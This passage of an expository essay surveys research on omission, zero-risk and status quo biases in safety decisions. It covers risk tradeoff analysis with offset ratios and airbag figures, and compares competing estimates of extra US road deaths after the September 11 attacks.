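The experiments on omission bias are closer to the drug example because they compare deaths from an action with deaths from doing nothing. In Ritov and Baron (1990), *Reluctance to vaccinate*, 53 undergraduates read about a disease that kills 10 of every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the disease completely, but its side effects would kill some children. The students had to give the highest number of deaths from the vaccine at which the government should still make it compulsory.

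Anyone who wanted the fewest deaths would accept up to 9. Only 9% of the students answered 9 or more, while 57% answered between 1 and 8, and 23% would accept no deaths at all. Some of them objected to compulsion, but that cannot explain the whole result, because students in a second experiment were just as cautious about vaccinating a child of their own.

That second experiment had 28 participants, 24 of whom gave usable answers. It also varied how the deaths came about. These are the average numbers of deaths per 10,000 vaccinated children that the students would accept when the flu would otherwise kill 10:

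| How vaccinated children die | For one's own child | For a law |
|---|---|---|
| From side effects of the vaccine | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| From flu that the vaccine itself causes | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| From ordinary flu, because the vaccine fails to protect them | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| From side effects, which can harm only a small risk group that no available test identifies | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| The same, with the explanation that a chemical in the body defines the risk group | 3.2 | 3.1 |

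A student who would accept 5.5 vaccine deaths to prevent 10 flu deaths is treating a flu death as about half as bad as a vaccine death. That discount would not make her reject the drug that kills 5 patients and saves 20 others. The students who would accept no vaccine deaths are giving deaths from the disease no weight, so they would reject the drug.

A later experiment in the same article gave far more extreme figures. Forty students completed a sentence saying how many of 100,000 children would have to die from flu before the student would vaccinate. When the vaccine killed 10 children, the average answer was 2,584. But a few very high answers can dominate an average like this. If one student had answered 100,000, the other 39 would have needed to average only about 86 to produce the same figure. The result shows that some students were very reluctant to vaccinate, but it doesn't show that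 a typical student would let 2,584 children die to avoid causing 10 deaths.

Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, criticized this line of research, partly because its fill-in-the-blank questions could confuse people and invite extreme answers. In their own experiment, most participants were willing to vaccinate despite the side effects. That result would not surprise Ritov and Baron, who write that most participants in the related studies show no bias. They argue that a substantial minority with the bias is enough to affect public policy or the success of a vaccination programme.

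The size of that minority depends on the question. In an experiment by Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), people considered a disease with a 20% chance of killing the patient and a treatment with a 15% chance. In 13% of cases, they refused the treatment because they did not want to be responsible for causing deaths. When the researchers swapped the two probabilities, making treatment the more dangerous option, people chose it in only 2% of cases. The results were much the same whether people imagined themselves as the patient, a physician or a public health official.

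Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2021) combined 21 samples from 13 articles in a meta-analysis of how people judge action and inaction. On average, people judged harmful actions more severely than harmful inaction, by a moderate 0.45 standard deviations, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 0.14 to 0.77. The researchers also found some signs that journals had published positive results more readily. The difference was larger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions. People may therefore condemn an official who causes a death more than one who allows it, yet choose fairly sensibly when the decision is their own.

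### Removing one risk completely

People can also misjudge total risk by focusing too much on a single source of harm. *Zero-risk bias* is a preference for eliminating one risk entirely over a larger reduction in total risk. Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther (1993), in *Attitudes toward managing hazardous waste*, looked for this bias in a postal survey of legislators, judges, economists, environmentalists, experts on waste policy and the heads of oil and chemical companies.

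The survey described two waste sites, one causing 8 cases of cancer a year and the other causing 4. Two of the cleanup plans would prevent 6 cases a year. A third would prevent only 5, but it would remove all the risk from the smaller site. Of those who answered, 42% ranked this third plan above at least one of the plans that would prevent one more case a year, though they did not necessarily rank it first.

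The 433 people who replied were not a representative sample. Only 9% of the legislators returned the questionnaire, compared with 45% of the judges. Baron and colleagues also warn that a postal survey cannot show why people answered as they did. Some may have thought that a clean site would need no more inspections or could become a park. Others may have judged each plan by the proportion of risk it removed, in which case 4 out of 4 looks better than 4 out of 8. Many respondents wanted companies to pay for cleaning up even harmless waste, so punishing polluters may have mattered to them as much as preventing cancer.

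A strict limit on new products would appeal to someone with this bias, because it can bring deaths from new drugs close to zero.

### Why people favour inaction

Many economists explain status quo bias by *loss aversion*, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. In one experiment, people who had been given a mug wanted about $7 to sell it, while people without one would pay only about $3. If people measure gains and losses from what they have now, almost any change involves a loss, and the gain has to be considerably larger than the loss to make up for it. But Samuelson and Zeckhauser found the bias even in problems like the road safety budget, which did not describe any option as a gain or a loss. Loss aversion may contribute, but they think it cannot be the only cause.

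Gal (2006), in *A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion*, argues that loss aversion isn't needed to explain the effect, because people act only when they have a motive and their preferences are often vague. For example, someone with no clear preference between a mug and any sum from $3 to $7 has no reason to trade one for the other, so she keeps whichever she has. To test this, Gal asked 110 students to imagine owning a quarter minted in Denver or Philadelphia and offered to swap it for one from the other city. More than 85% kept their coin. Loss aversion can hardly explain this, because the two coins were worth the same.

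Inertia is a good explanation for inaction when little depends on the choice. It is less convincing for refusing the vaccine, because a parent who could cut a child's risk of death from 10 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000 has an obvious motive to act. To explain the refusal, Gal would have to say that the parent finds the two risks too similar to tell apart or has a competing motive not to vaccinate.

That motive may be the fear of regret. Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe parents who need to run a 15-minute errand by car. Most would never leave their baby asleep at home, because they could not forgive themselves if there were a fire. Many would take the baby along without hesitation, though the car is arguably about ten times as dangerous. Since both choices involve doing something, the parents are avoiding the one that would look negligent afterwards, rather than simply avoiding action.

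Regret can also favour action. Connolly and Reb's participants tended to say they would vaccinate to avoid regret, and a parent whose unvaccinated child died of flu would have good reason to regret not vaccinating. How regret affects a parent's choice depends on which outcome she imagines and what other parents would normally do.

Ritov and Baron's experiments provide better evidence for another explanation, that people hold themselves responsible only for harm they cause. Students who explained their answers often mentioned responsibility. One wrote, "It would have been my fault if the child died from the vaccine". The table supports this explanation, because the students accepted more deaths when the vaccine failed than when it killed. They made almost no distinction between death from side effects and death from flu that the vaccine caused, so the type of illness mattered less to them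 than whether the vaccine had caused it.

The first experiment included a similar comparison. When students read that the side effects would kill only children who would have died of the disease anyway, the share willing to accept 9 deaths rose from 9% to 47%. A vaccine that kills 9 children leads to the same total number of deaths in both versions, but in the original version some of the children who die would have lived without the vaccine. This difference is a moral reason for the students' reluctance as well as a psychological cause of it, because one can argue that nobody should sacrifice those children for the others (the earlier discussion of doing and allowing harm covers how far that argument goes). Being influenced by this difference therefore doesn't make the students' judgement an error.

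In most experiments, people keep the status quo by doing nothing, so either status quo bias or omission bias could produce the result. Ritov and Baron report that they separated the two biases in another study by asking whether people would act to prevent a change. They found that the critical difference was between acting and not acting. Xiao and colleagues, however, cite some evidence that the two biases operate independently. If Ritov and Baron are right, people should be less protective of a status quo that takes action to maintain.

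### When people prefer to act

Some people who face a danger would rather act than leave things alone. Patt and Zeckhauser (2000), in *Action Bias and Environmental Decisions*, used surveys about imaginary environmental decisions to study *action bias*, a preference for acting even when inaction would do more good. They suggest that people lean towards inaction when they expect bad outcomes and towards action when they expect good ones. Baron and Ritov, in *Reference points and omission bias*, found a similar pattern when they varied whether an act or an omission led to the better of two outcomes. People always judged an act that led to the worse outcome more harshly than an omission that led to it. For the better outcome, the difference shrank or reversed, so people sometimes gave more credit for acting than for not acting.

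People can also feel obliged to act when they expect a loss. Bar-Eli and colleagues (2007) examined 286 penalty kicks in professional football. Goalkeepers dived to one side in about 94% of them, although they would have saved more by staying in the middle. The researchers argue that goalkeepers dive because diving is the norm, which makes conceding a goal feel worse after standing still than after diving.

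A decision-maker's role can also affect whether people favour action. Ritov and Baron mention an earlier study in which people favoured action when the decision-maker was responsible for others. This fits poorly with Spranca and colleagues' finding that people were equally reluctant to act whether they imagined themselves as patients or officials, and neither result necessarily carries over to a real agency. A regulator whose job is to keep dangerous drugs off the market may see rejecting a drug as normal, yet feel compelled to announce new rules after an accident. In both cases, the regulator could be ignoring the total harm.

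It is hard to blame bad safety decisions on a general preference for the status quo, because a bias towards inaction would lead people to adopt too few safety measures as well as too few new technologies. For example, it would favour keeping asbestos in a country that already used it and keeping it out of a country that did not.

### Accepting a risk is different from overlooking it

None of the experiments on vaccines or waste shows that people think the status quo is safe. Ritov and Baron told their students that flu would kill 10 in 10,000 children. The students who refused the vaccine knew this but gave deaths from inaction less weight, or excused them. The people who ranked the cleanup plans also knew how many cancers each site caused. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's students preferred current options, but most of the problems they were given did not involve danger.

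These experiments could not have shown that people overlook the risk, because the researchers always pointed out the alternative and described the consequences of inaction. Samuelson and Zeckhauser note that, in everyday life, people may not realize they have a decision to make. A town that has always had a ferry may never discuss the ferry's 8 deaths a year. If so, the experiments do not test the main way people neglect the status quo.

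Few studies of these biases test the belief directly by asking people how dangerous they think each option is, without telling them first. *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, by Asch, Baron and colleagues, reports one that did, a postal survey sent to 200 subscribers to a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Of the 103 who replied, the 43 who had refused the vaccine for their children, or said they would, were more likely than the others to believe that vaccinating was more dangerous than not vaccinating.

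Many of those parents may have been choosing the option they thought was safer. If so, better information could change their minds, whereas it would do little to persuade someone who knows the figures and still refuses. But parents may also have adopted the belief to justify a decision they had already made, and a survey taken at one time cannot show which came first. The parents said the vaccine was more dangerous than whooping cough, but they may still have thought the disease dangerous. For an individual child they may have been close to right, since a child whose neighbours are all vaccinated is unlikely to catch the disease.

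People make large factual mistakes about familiar dangers. Participants in a study by Slovic and colleagues thought that accidents killed about as many Americans as diseases. Someone who underestimates disease that badly will also underestimate how much a new medicine could prevent. But the study compared one familiar danger with another, so it does not show that people underestimate familiar dangers more than new ones.

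Ritov and Baron found that missing information about a vaccine's risk made many students less willing to vaccinate, but that students largely neglected missing information about the disease. They told 30 students that only some children, whom nobody could identify, were susceptible to dying from the vaccine. The overall risk was the same as before, but 18 students became less willing to vaccinate and only 3 became more willing. When the students read the same thing about susceptibility to the flu, their willingness did not clearly change, with 8 becoming less willing and 10 more willing.

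The students do not seem to have assumed that their own child was in the vulnerable group. That assumption should have made them more reluctant when the risk to that group was higher, and a further experiment found no sign of this. Ritov and Baron think that people want missing information before they act, even when they cannot get it. These results are probably the closest the experiments come to showing that people treat the status quo as if it carried no risk, but they show only that a small group of students disregarded uncertainty about a known danger, not that they believed the danger did not exist.

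### When the preference is a mistake

A preference for the status quo can be sensible. Changing may be expensive, or the current option may be the only one whose faults people know. It can also be reasonable to analyse a decision carefully once and then stop thinking about it, since analysis takes time. Samuelson and Zeckhauser list all of these reasons, but think they hardly applied to most of the decision problems in their experiments. These reasons usually do apply to real safety decisions, so the fact that an agency keeps its old rules does not by itself show bias.

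Officials and companies also have reasons for inaction that do not concern total harm. In 1987, the only American manufacturer of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus set aside 70% of the price to cover lawsuits. Ritov and Baron point out that courts held manufacturers liable for the injuries their products caused, but not for the illnesses they could have prevented by making a new product. If there is a mistake, it is in the law that makes inaction cheaper, not in the judgment of a company that stays out of such a market.

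*The Reversal Test* (2006), by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, proposes a way to detect status quo bias. Its main example is a safe treatment that would raise everyone's intelligence a little. Many people expect this to have bad consequences overall. The *reversal test* asks them whether a small loss of intelligence would also be bad. If they say yes, they are committed to the view that the present level happens to be about the best possible. That would be a remarkable coincidence, so Bostrom and Ord think people who hold this view owe an explanation. If they have none, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

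Sometimes there is a good explanation. Someone may have chosen the present level because it was best, evolution may have favoured it, or moving in either direction may be costly or risky. The test therefore shifts the burden of proof to those who defend the present level, but it does not prove them wrong. In Samuelson and Zeckhauser's budget problem, students who kept 70% for cars when that was the current share could have said that the agency must have had its reasons. Students who kept 30% when that was the current share could have said the same, although the two shares cannot both be best.

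The *double reversal test* deals with the objection that making a change has its own drawbacks. Suppose a chemical enters the water supply and would gradually lower everyone's intelligence. A treatment that permanently raises intelligence by the same amount would offset the loss, and most people would presumably want it. Years later the chemical starts to disappear, and intelligence will rise above its original level unless people undo the treatment. If undoing the treatment seems wrong, the higher level cannot be so bad. Bostrom and Ord conclude that there is a strong case for the treatment even if the chemical had never appeared.

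The second answer could itself be biased. Undoing the treatment would require an action that makes everyone less intelligent than they would otherwise be. Someone with an omission bias would object to this action even if she thought the higher level of intelligence slightly worse. The test is more convincing if people give the same answer when they imagine that the level will fall back unless they act to keep it up.

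Both tests need something that can go up or down, like a budget share or a speed limit. For a choice between separate options, one can swap which option people already have, as in the example of the neighbouring town that had the bridge and turned down the ferry. A person who would keep the ferry in one town and the bridge in the other has to justify this by the cost of changing or another real difference between the towns.

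The philosopher Jacob Nebel defends one such explanation in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015), arguing that it is sometimes fully rational to prefer the status quo as such. On some theories, preferences are rational as long as they fit together, and Nebel thinks a preference for what already exists cannot plausibly be called irrational on those theories. One argument against circular preferences is that someone who has them will pay a penny for each swap until she is poorer. That argument does not obviously apply here, because a person who prefers whatever she has will refuse to swap.

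Other theories hold that a preference has to respond to real reasons. Nebel argues that existing things of value may give people such a reason, so it can be right to keep something good even when it could be replaced with something slightly better. Few people would trade an old friend for a new one who was a little kinder and funnier, or demolish a medieval church to build a somewhat more beautiful one. People who refuse don't have to believe that the friend or the church is the best possible, so they could fail the reversal test and still be reasonable.

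This form of conservatism favors keeping valuable things unless a large enough improvement outweighs them. The people of the river town might love their old ferry and reasonably accept some extra danger or expense to keep it, but they would have no similar reason to preserve the 8 deaths a year.

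## How analysts count the risks that a safety measure creates

People who fully count deaths from inaction can still choose badly if they overlook deaths that a safety measure causes. Analysts look for such deaths by estimating how much the measure would reduce its target risk and what countervailing risks it would create, then comparing the two. Graham and Wiener named this method *risk tradeoff analysis*.

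### Four kinds of countervailing risk

Graham and Wiener classify a countervailing risk by whether it is the same kind of harm as the target risk and whether it falls on the same people. The legal scholars Rascoff and Revesz, in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, a critical article from 2002, reproduce the four categories:

| | Same kind of harm | Different kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Same people | Risk offset | Risk substitution |
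| Different people | Risk transfer | Risk transformation |

The driver's airbag created a risk offset, because it saved some drivers from dying in crashes but killed other drivers. Removing chlorine from drinking water is a risk substitution. Chlorine may cause some cancers, but it also kills microbes, so the people who drink the water may swap a risk of cancer for a risk of infection.

The passenger airbag transferred risk, since it protected adults while all the people it killed were children. Recycling lead batteries can also transfer risk. It is meant to reduce lead poisoning, but the smelters release lead into the air that their workers and neighbours breathe. Fuel-economy standards are an example of risk transformation. They are meant to reduce pollution, but they can lead people to buy smaller cars, which protect their occupants less well in a crash. Rascoff and Revesz point out that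 the people who breathe exhaust fumes may largely be the same people who ride in cars, in which case the standards are closer to risk substitution.

Douglas and Wildavsky's warning about moving risk concerned transfers and transformations, where someone new has to bear the harm.

Rascoff and Revesz prefer to classify countervailing risks by how the measure leads to them:

- In a *direct tradeoff*, the measure itself is dangerous. A flame retardant called Tris protected children in their pyjamas from fire but increased their risk of cancer.
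- In a *substitution effect*, people switch to something else that is dangerous. When the United States banned the sweeteners called cyclamates as a cancer risk, consumers turned to saccharin, which came under the same suspicion.
- In a *lulling effect*, people take less care because they feel safer (the next section covers measurements of this).
- In a *health-health tradeoff*, the cost of a rule makes people poorer and therefore less healthy.

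The word "substitution" means different things in the two schemes. Under Graham and Wiener's table, the switch to saccharin is a risk offset, because the same consumers faced the same kind of harm. Their table is more useful for judging whether a measure is fair, and the list is more useful for judging the evidence. This is because the list reflects the length of the chain of events between a measure and a death, and an analyst has more steps to prove when that chain is longer.

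### Adding up the total

For any measure,

net reduction in harm = T − C + A

where T is the reduction in the target risk, C is the countervailing risk and A is the ancillary benefit. The *offset ratio* is C/T, the harm that the measure adds elsewhere divided by the harm it removes from its target. If the ratio is above 1, the measure does net harm unless ancillary benefits make up the difference.

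The airbag figures that Wiener cites give these results, with A set at zero because they include no ancillary benefit:

| Airbag | Lives saved (T) | Deaths caused (C) | Net lives saved | Offset ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's | 1,500 | 19 | 1,481 | 0.01 |
| Passenger's | 164 | 32 | 132 | 0.20 |
| Both | 1,664 | 51 | 1,613 | 0.03 |

The passenger's airbag has a much higher ratio than the combined 0.03, and even that higher ratio is an average over very different people. *The Unintended Consequences of Safety Regulation* (Abdukadirov, 2013), a study from the market-oriented Mercatus Center, cites an estimate that airbags reduced deaths by 24% among adults but increased them by 34% among children under 10. By that estimate, the offset ratio for young children as a group was above 1.

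T has to be an estimate because investigators can identify the people an airbag kills but not the people it saves. Analysts often estimate T by comparing death rates with and without a device. That comparison already includes the deaths the device caused, so subtracting C would count them twice. The table treats 1,500 and 164 as totals before subtracting those deaths.

Wiener represents a regulator's choices as a curve called the *risk protection frontier*. Each point on the curve is a combination of protection against the target risk and protection against the countervailing risk that society can achieve with its present technology and resources. Switching to airbags that inflate less forcefully is a move along the curve, because they kill fewer children but also save fewer adults. A "smart" airbag that protected both children and adults would move the whole curve outward. Wiener calls such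 improvements "risk-superior", and they are a reason not to treat a technology's measured offset ratio as permanent.

Analysts also have to decide when to stop counting, because side effects have side effects of their own. For example, limits on sulphur pollution led some American power companies to burn natural gas instead of coal. Burning gas releases about half as much carbon dioxide, which is an ancillary benefit. But gas also leaks from wells and pipes, and the methane in it warms the climate too. Wiener suggests minimizing the combined cost of further analysis and of the errors that remain without it. By that standard, the American road safety agency probably stopped too early. Abdukadirov reports that the agency based its 1984 rule partly on crash tests with a dummy the size of an adult man. A few tests with a child-sized dummy would have cost little compared with the deaths they might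 have prevented.

### When the cost of a rule is the danger

An expensive safety rule might kill people even if it creates no hazard of its own, because complying with it can make people poorer. Sunstein (1996), in *Health-Health Tradeoffs*, explains several ways this could happen. People with less money tend to live in worse housing and are less likely to have smoke detectors, and the stress of poverty may harm their health.

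In 1990, the decision analyst Ralph Keeney estimated that regulation may cause one death for every $7.25 million it costs (in 1980 dollars). Rascoff and Revesz convert that figure to $14.7 million in 1999 dollars. Three other supporters of the method, Lutter, Morrall and Viscusi, later estimated about $15 million.

If a rule costs c for each life it saves, and every k of cost induces one death, then

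offset ratio = c/k

With k at $14.7 million, a rule that costs more than that per life saved causes more deaths than it prevents. At the time, the EPA valued a life at about $6 million in its cost-benefit analyses. The two tests can disagree:

| Cost per life saved | Deaths induced per life saved | Cost-benefit test at $6 million a life | Test by total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | 0.2 | accept | accept |
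| $10 million | 0.7 | reject | accept |
| $30 million | 2.0 | reject | reject |

The cost-benefit test is stricter, so any rule that would fail under Keeney's figure already fails that test, provided that saving lives is the rule's only benefit. Keeney's figure therefore matters mostly where the law forbids an agency to weigh costs, and Rascoff and Revesz argue that this is partly why the method became popular. An agency that can use cost-benefit analysis should not also count the induced deaths, because the calculation already includes the money people lose, and part of that money's value to them was the health it could have bought.

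In 1992, the White House budget office suspended its review of proposed limits on more than 600 workplace air contaminants. It wanted the workplace safety agency to consider whether the cost of compliance would reduce workers' incomes and so damage their health. Senator Edward Kennedy called this "Alice in Wonderland economics". Within days of a Senate hearing, the budget office let the rule go forward. Congress's auditors later found that the budget office had used the argument to get around a legal ban on cost-benefit analysis, and had applied the method incorrectly.

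Researchers agree that richer people tend to live longer but disagree about why. Illness can make people poor, because sick people earn less and pay more for treatment. To the extent that this explains the pattern, taking money from healthy people will not kill them. Keeney assumed that lower income causes deaths and, according to Rascoff and Revesz, gave no theory of how. They cite a careful later attempt to determine which way the effect runs, but it was inconclusive. Methods varied widely among the studies in a table that Sunstein reproduces. Some researchers adjusted for people's earlier disabilities and education. The National Institutes of Health adjusted for neither earlier health nor education in its study, so it could easily have mistaken an effect of illness for an effect of poverty.

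The number of deaths also depends on who pays. Rascoff and Revesz observe that Bill Gates's health is unlikely to suffer if he has to spend $6 million to save a life, but very poor people's health may suffer if they have to pay. A government that worries about this could change who pays without loosening the rule.

Compliance costs are also someone's income. If cleaning up toxic sites gives jobs to people who were unemployed, then by Keeney's argument those people should live longer. This only partly answers Keeney, because workers who would have found equally good jobs elsewhere gain nothing, and society loses whatever they would have produced there.

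Some critics of regulation go further than Keeney and compare a rule with the best other use of the money. Tengs and Graham studied 185 life-saving measures in the United States, which together cost $21.4 billion a year and prevented 56,700 deaths. They calculated that the same money could save about twice as many lives if all of it went to the most efficient measures. Graham called the existing pattern of spending "statistical murder". The Congressional Research Service's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Tradeoffs* explains why officials can seldom act on such figures. An official who rejects a rule on air pollution leaves the money with companies and their customers, and cannot make them spend it on vaccinations. Even public money is hard to move. When the Clinton administration proposed a coordinated plan for clean water, five subcommittees in each chamber of Congress controlled parts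 of the budget, and each weighed its part against its other priorities.

Wiener compares the effect of lost income to triage, in which treating one patient leaves less for another, and countervailing risk to a side effect of the treatment. The distinction helps in judging the evidence, because doctors can establish that an airbag killed a particular child, but nobody can identify a person who died because a rule lowered incomes. Very expensive rules probably do cause some deaths by lowering incomes, but the estimate of $14.7 million is too uncertain to justify rejecting a rule that costs somewhat more than that per life saved.

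### The side effects that analysts leave out

People who warn about the side effects of regulation often compare it with medicine. Rascoff and Revesz respond that drugs also have good side effects. Doctors first used aspirin for pain and fever, then found that it reduces the risk of heart attacks. Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors gave to pregnant women for nausea, caused severe birth defects, and its makers withdrew it in 1961. In 1998, American regulators approved it to treat a painful complication of leprosy.

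Safety and environmental rules can have good side effects too. Limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust were meant to reduce air pollution, but the gas can also kill people in closed garages. By 1989, an idling American car gave off less than a sixtieth as much carbon monoxide as a 1967 model. Accidental deaths from exhaust fell by half over about the same period, although one would have expected them to double as the number of people and cars grew. Artificial wetlands that treat sewage also provide wildlife habitat and reduce flooding.

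In some cases the ancillary benefit is large enough to change a decision. Burtraw and colleagues modelled an American tax of $25 per metric ton of carbon and found that it would also reduce ordinary air pollution, a benefit worth about $13 to $14 for each ton of carbon cut. Companies would make any cut that cost them less than $25 a ton, so the ancillary benefit would cover more than half the cost of even the most expensive cuts, without counting the benefit to the climate. But such estimates vary widely. An earlier comparison of eight ways to model the benefit gave values from about $3 to $79 a ton.

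Rascoff and Revesz found that almost everyone who wrote about risk tradeoffs at the time, including scholars, judges and legislators, discussed harmful side effects but not beneficial ones. In the accounting identity, these writers subtracted the harms (C) but left out the benefits (A), which biased their results against regulation. Rascoff and Revesz attribute this habit to the history of risk tradeoff analysis, which developed alongside cost-benefit analysis during two campaigns to reduce regulation, after Ronald Reagan's election in 1980 and after Republicans won Congress in 1994. People who had no objection to regulation later adopted the method in the same form.

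Graham and Wiener did consider ancillary benefits, or "coincident risk reductions", but expected them to be rarer than countervailing risks. Well-organized groups press regulators to reduce the risks they face. If the resulting rule shifts danger onto people who aren't represented in the discussion, the regulator has little reason to prevent it. They saw no comparable pressure that would produce unplanned benefits. A regulator who noticed that a rule would benefit another group might also ask that group for support in return, or narrow the rule to avoid providing the benefit without getting anything back.

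Rascoff and Revesz reply that this explanation applies at most to transfers and transformations, because a group has no reason to press for a rule that puts a new risk on its own members. The explanation also assumes that each group cares about a single risk, while large environmental organizations campaign about many. A group that wants a rule might even prefer one with ancillary benefits, since the people who gain from them could become allies. And a regulator often cannot remove the benefits, because the same action produces both effects. For example, a power company that burns less coal to reduce sulphur pollution will also emit less carbon dioxide.

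These replies show that Graham and Wiener had not established that ancillary benefits are rarer than harmful side effects. But the article's examples do not show that the two are equally common, since anyone can list good side effects or bad ones. Abdukadirov notes that no study has measured how often regulators face risk tradeoffs.

The way American institutions review rules may add to the bias. Rascoff and Revesz think agencies tend to overlook both kinds of side effect because each agency concentrates on its own task. The White House office that reviews their rules has mostly looked for reasons to weaken them, so it draws attention to the harmful side effects. An exception came in 2001, when John Graham, Wiener's co-author, sent two agencies letters from the office suggesting new rules that might be beneficial.

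In court, an agency generally has to defend a rule with the reasons it gave when it made the rule. If a company objects that the agency ignored a countervailing risk, the agency cannot respond by citing an ancillary benefit that it also ignored. Companies also have more to gain from suing than environmental groups do, because a judge who finds fault with a rule usually cancels it while the agency reconsiders. The delay helps a company that wants a weaker rule, but it can leave an environmental group that wants a stricter one with no new rule for years.

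In the 1990s, the EPA tightened its limit on ground-level ozone, a part of smog that damages the lungs. Industry groups objected that ozone also blocks ultraviolet light, so reducing it could cause more skin cancer and cataracts. The agency replied that the law did not allow it to consider ozone's benefits. In 1999, an appeals court disagreed, calling it "bizarre" to look at "only one half of a substance's health effects". The agency then studied the extra harm and concluded that it was negligible compared with the health benefits of the new limit, although some economists complained that the agency had ignored part of the evidence. The court was right to require the study. But Rascoff and Revesz point out that the court did not mention ancillary benefits, the good side effects of a rule, which the law presumably required the agency to consider just as much.

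They ask agencies to look for ancillary benefits as carefully as for countervailing risks when they first draft a rule. Abdukadirov, writing eleven years later, thinks agencies already count ancillary benefits readily, because these strengthen the case for a rule, but have strong incentives to overlook countervailing risks. Practice may have changed in those years, or each side may have noticed the omissions that hurt its own cause. An agency can satisfy both sides by publishing separate estimates of T, C and A, so that readers can easily see if one is missing.

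### Who uses the argument

Wiener argues that concern about countervailing risk "has no political brand". Conservatives may worry about the side effects of environmental rules, while liberals may worry about those of dams, police chases and long prison sentences. In California in 1994, police chases ended in 1,983 collisions that killed 39 people.

Solar geoengineering is the idea of cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. Critics complain that the language of "risk against risk" comes mostly from people who want to proceed with it. A supporter might say that spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere is dangerous, but a much hotter planet is more dangerous. Critics object that this leaves out other options, such as cutting emissions faster, and makes geoengineering look better by comparing it only with a terrible alternative.

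They may be right about who makes this argument. As in the disputes over American regulation, it mostly helped people who wanted an activity to continue or begin. But their motives do not make the comparison false. The danger of unchecked warming is a poor argument for geoengineering if emissions cuts could prevent most of the warming in time, but leaving it out would be just as misleading if they could not.

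### When a risk moves from one group to another

The accounting identity gives every death the same weight, which is easiest to defend when the same people face both risks. A driver's airbag might kill her, but it is far more likely to save her, so almost any driver would choose to have one. The risk still varies among drivers, though. Wiener notes that airbags can kill small adults as well as children.

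The passenger's airbag is harder to defend. An analyst could give each child's death a weight w and compare 164 with 32w. The airbag does more good than harm if w is below about 5. An analyst who counted years of life might set w at around 2, since a child loses more years than an adult, and would still favour the airbag. But someone who thinks a safety device must not make any group of children less safe would reject it at any value of w. Better crash data could change both figures but would not settle this disagreement.

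Sunstein treats a reduction in total risk as only a first approximation to good policy. He thinks people reasonably care not only how many die, but also whether those at risk chose the risk and whether they bear it unfairly. He also warns that interest groups may campaign for a rule because it moves a risk onto someone else. An analyst who reports only the total could help such a group by making a small overall gain look like a benefit to everyone.

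People who take on a risk may also have agreed to it and been compensated. Wiener suggests that workers who clean up toxic sites accept the danger more freely than nearby residents and are better compensated for it. By the same reasoning, a lead smelter's neighbours may have a stronger complaint than its workers, even if both breathe the same amount of lead. An analyst can say how many people are in each group, how much their risk rises and what they receive in return. Whoever approves the recycling plant still has to decide how much harm to its neighbours is acceptable in exchange for less lead poisoning elsewhere.

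## What happened to total harm after real safety measures

Every offset ratio depends on an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, such as how many Americans would have died on the roads in 2002 without the attacks of September 2001, or how many Japanese people would have died of cold if Japan had kept its reactors running. Researchers base these estimates on earlier years, other regions or other groups of people, and their choice of comparison can change the result severalfold.

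### Driving instead of flying after September 11

On 11 September 2001, hijackers crashed four airliners in the United States and killed about 3,000 people. Many Americans then avoided flying. Americans flew 20% fewer miles in October than a year earlier, and still 12% fewer in December.

After the September 11 attacks, some Americans drove instead of flying. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006), the German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,600 additional road deaths over the following year. He argues that people avoid *dread risks*, which kill many people at once, much more than risks that kill as many gradually. He notes that preventable medical errors killed an estimated 44,000 to 98,000 people a year in American hospitals, yet few people would avoid hospitals even after learning this.

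Americans drove more after the attacks, especially on long-distance roads, as we would expect if travellers swapped flights for drives. In the first eight months of 2001, they drove 0.9% more miles than a year earlier. The increase was about 3% from October 2001 to September 2002, then fell to 0.5%. On rural interstate highways, the increase reached 5.2% in the last three months of 2001.

To estimate the extra deaths, Gigerenzer took the average number of fatal crashes in the same months of 1996 to 2000 and added nine a month, because early 2001 had been slightly worse than average. Over the twelve months from October 2001, there were 1,505 more fatal crashes than this baseline, or about 1,595 more deaths. He gives no confidence interval. The excess averaged 125 crashes a month, while the largest deviation in the five baseline years was typically about 115, so one such month would have been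 only slightly unusual. Twelve in a row are harder to explain by chance, although they are not independent evidence, because the same economic conditions and fuel prices can affect all of them.

Other estimates differ widely. Gigerenzer's earlier article, *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, covered only the last three months of 2001 and estimated 353 extra deaths. For the same months, Sivak and Flannagan (2004) estimated 1,018 in *Consequences for road traffic fatalities of the reduction in flying*. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon estimated 344 a month in late 2001 in *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, while *Driving under the influence (of stress)* (2009) reports no significant national increase in deaths or miles driven.

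| Study | How it estimates the deaths to expect | Extra deaths, October to December 2001 | Extra deaths in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigerenzer (2006) | Average of 1996 to 2000, slightly raised | about 340 | 1,595 over a year |
| Sivak and Flannagan | Change from 2000 to 2001 in the months before September | 1,018 | not estimated |
| Blalock and colleagues | Statistical model with time trends, weather and road conditions | about 1,030 | about 2,170 |
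| *Driving under the influence (of stress)* | Reanalysis of Gigerenzer's data | no significant national increase | not estimated |

Gigerenzer's estimate differs from Sivak and Flannagan's almost entirely because they used different baselines for expected deaths. According to the University of Michigan's *Roadway deaths up after 9/11 due largely to local driving* (2004), the 1,018 extra deaths put the toll 9% above what was expected, which implies an expected toll of about 11,300. Gigerenzer's baseline implies about 12,000. This 6% difference in the expected toll was enough to triple the estimate of extra deaths.

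Blalock and colleagues find that extra deaths were most numerous just after the attacks and then declined, while Gigerenzer's estimates rise from about 110 a month in late 2001 to about 140 a month in 2002. Fear of flying should presumably fade, so the declining pattern fits Gigerenzer's explanation better than his own figures do. But the total from Blalock and colleagues is uncertain too. The Cornell Daily Sun (2005) reported a figure of 1,200 from an early version of their research, covering "the months following" the attacks.

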